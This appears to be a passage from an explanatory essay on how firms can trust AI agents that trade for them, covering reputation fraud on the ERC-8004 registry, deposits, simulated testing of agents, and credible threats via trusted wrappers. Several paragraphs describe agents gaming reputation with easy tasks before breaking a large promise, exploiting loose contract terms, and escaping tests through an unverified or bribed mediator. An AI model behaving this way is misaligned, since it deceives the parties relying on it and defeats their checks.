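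Reputation is poor evidence when strangers can manufacture it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a protocol that lets AI agents register an identity and collect feedback on a blockchain. Owners can't rate their own agents, but they can create other accounts that do. The study covered three blockchains from the protocol's launch in January 2026 to 13 May, by which time more than 170,000 agents had registered.

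| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who showed signs of coordinated fake accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after the removal of those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two main networks. For high-stakes deals, the protocol also provides for stronger evidence, such as staked money, mathematical proofs or enclave attestations. But Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the registry for this evidence on any of the three networks.

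A's reputation is harder to fake because A is a known firm with premises and customers, but it could still mislead B. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A could keep a hundred promises worth 50 euros each and then break one worth thousands. The paper therefore distinguishes reputation, which is a public record, from trust, which is a private threshold that depends on the task, much like B's 0.375.

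**Deposits** have to grow with the amount A could gain by cheating. With the earlier deposit of 30,000 euros and an inspector who discovers half of all breaches, A's expected loss from cheating is 15,000 euros. If cheating saves 5 euros a valve, A gains by it when it needs more than 3,000 valves. If it needs 10,000, the deposit would have to be 100,000 euros. Sun and colleagues gave a similar warning about penalties when a rare deception brings an extremely large gain.

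Deposits and insurance also need a trusted base. With a deposit, somebody has to hold the money, receive the inspector's report and pay B, so most of the payment components in the table are needed again. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* notes that an automatic remedy needs the same analysis as any other tool. It also mentions insurance, which depends on what events the policy covers and what evidence supports a claim.

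#### Evidence about the agent

Rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, whereas an agent that reliably honours its promises would also handle cases that the contract leaves out, and it wouldn't exploit a loose definition of "valve". B could also test the agent in ways that nobody could test a human buyer. For example, B could put copies of A's agent through 1,000 independent simulated purchases in which a rival offers valves at 45 euros. If none switched, B could be 95% confident that the agent switches in less than about 0.3% of such cases.

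*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends research on agents that read each other's code, or run it as a simulation, before they deal with each other. In theory this can reduce the losses from mistrust, but reading each other's code has no practical applications yet, and when the paper was written nobody had studied simulation with real-world strategic agents.

B's first difficulty is knowing that A will run the agent B tested. Sun and colleagues point out that this requires proof. If A won't reveal the agent's parameters, a mediator has to vouch for them, and A could bribe the mediator with little risk because no single agent could prove the deception. Attestation could replace the mediator, but it would put the chip maker and the data centre back in the trusted base.

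A also has good reason to refuse the tests. B could offer valves to copies of the agent at 47, 48, 49 and 50 euros, find the highest price they accept, and charge A that price.

Even if A cooperates, it can stop using the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a user can shut down an agent whose commitment depends on changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A's buyer can then telephone the rival. Evidence about the agent is therefore most useful to a supplier that trusts A but doubts its software.

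### Credible threats

Once both firms accept a trusted base, either can also use it to make credible threats. Suppose A has promised to buy only from B, and B then demands a "handling fee" of 20,000 euros on top of its quote of 50 euros a valve, saying it will ship nothing until A pays. A would normally ignore the threat, because B would be giving up its own 80,000 euros. But if a wrapper that A trusts holds the only login to B's dispatch system and will not release it before the fee arrives, A has to take the threat seriously. If a stoppage would cost A 25,000 euros, paying the fee is cheaper.

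*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Reputation is less suited to threats, because building a reputation for carrying them out requires someone to do so, accept the losses and escape punishment, whereas a wrapper can make even a first threat credible.

A could protect itself by committing first. If its wrapper blocks any payment to B above the quoted price, and B knows this, B gains nothing from the threat. But if both firms commit before either learns of the other's commitment, B ships nothing and A pays nothing, leaving B with a loss of 80,000 euros and A with a loss of 25,000. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of such "commitment races", in which parties rush to make incompatible commitments. A simpler protection is a clause that ends the exclusivity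 if B fails to deliver within an agreed time.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that certain contracts could require additional approval or disclosure before the parties may use a wrapper. The approver would have to recognise a threat, which can be difficult because "B ships nothing until A pays" is extortion in this example but also describes any supplier's terms for payment in advance.
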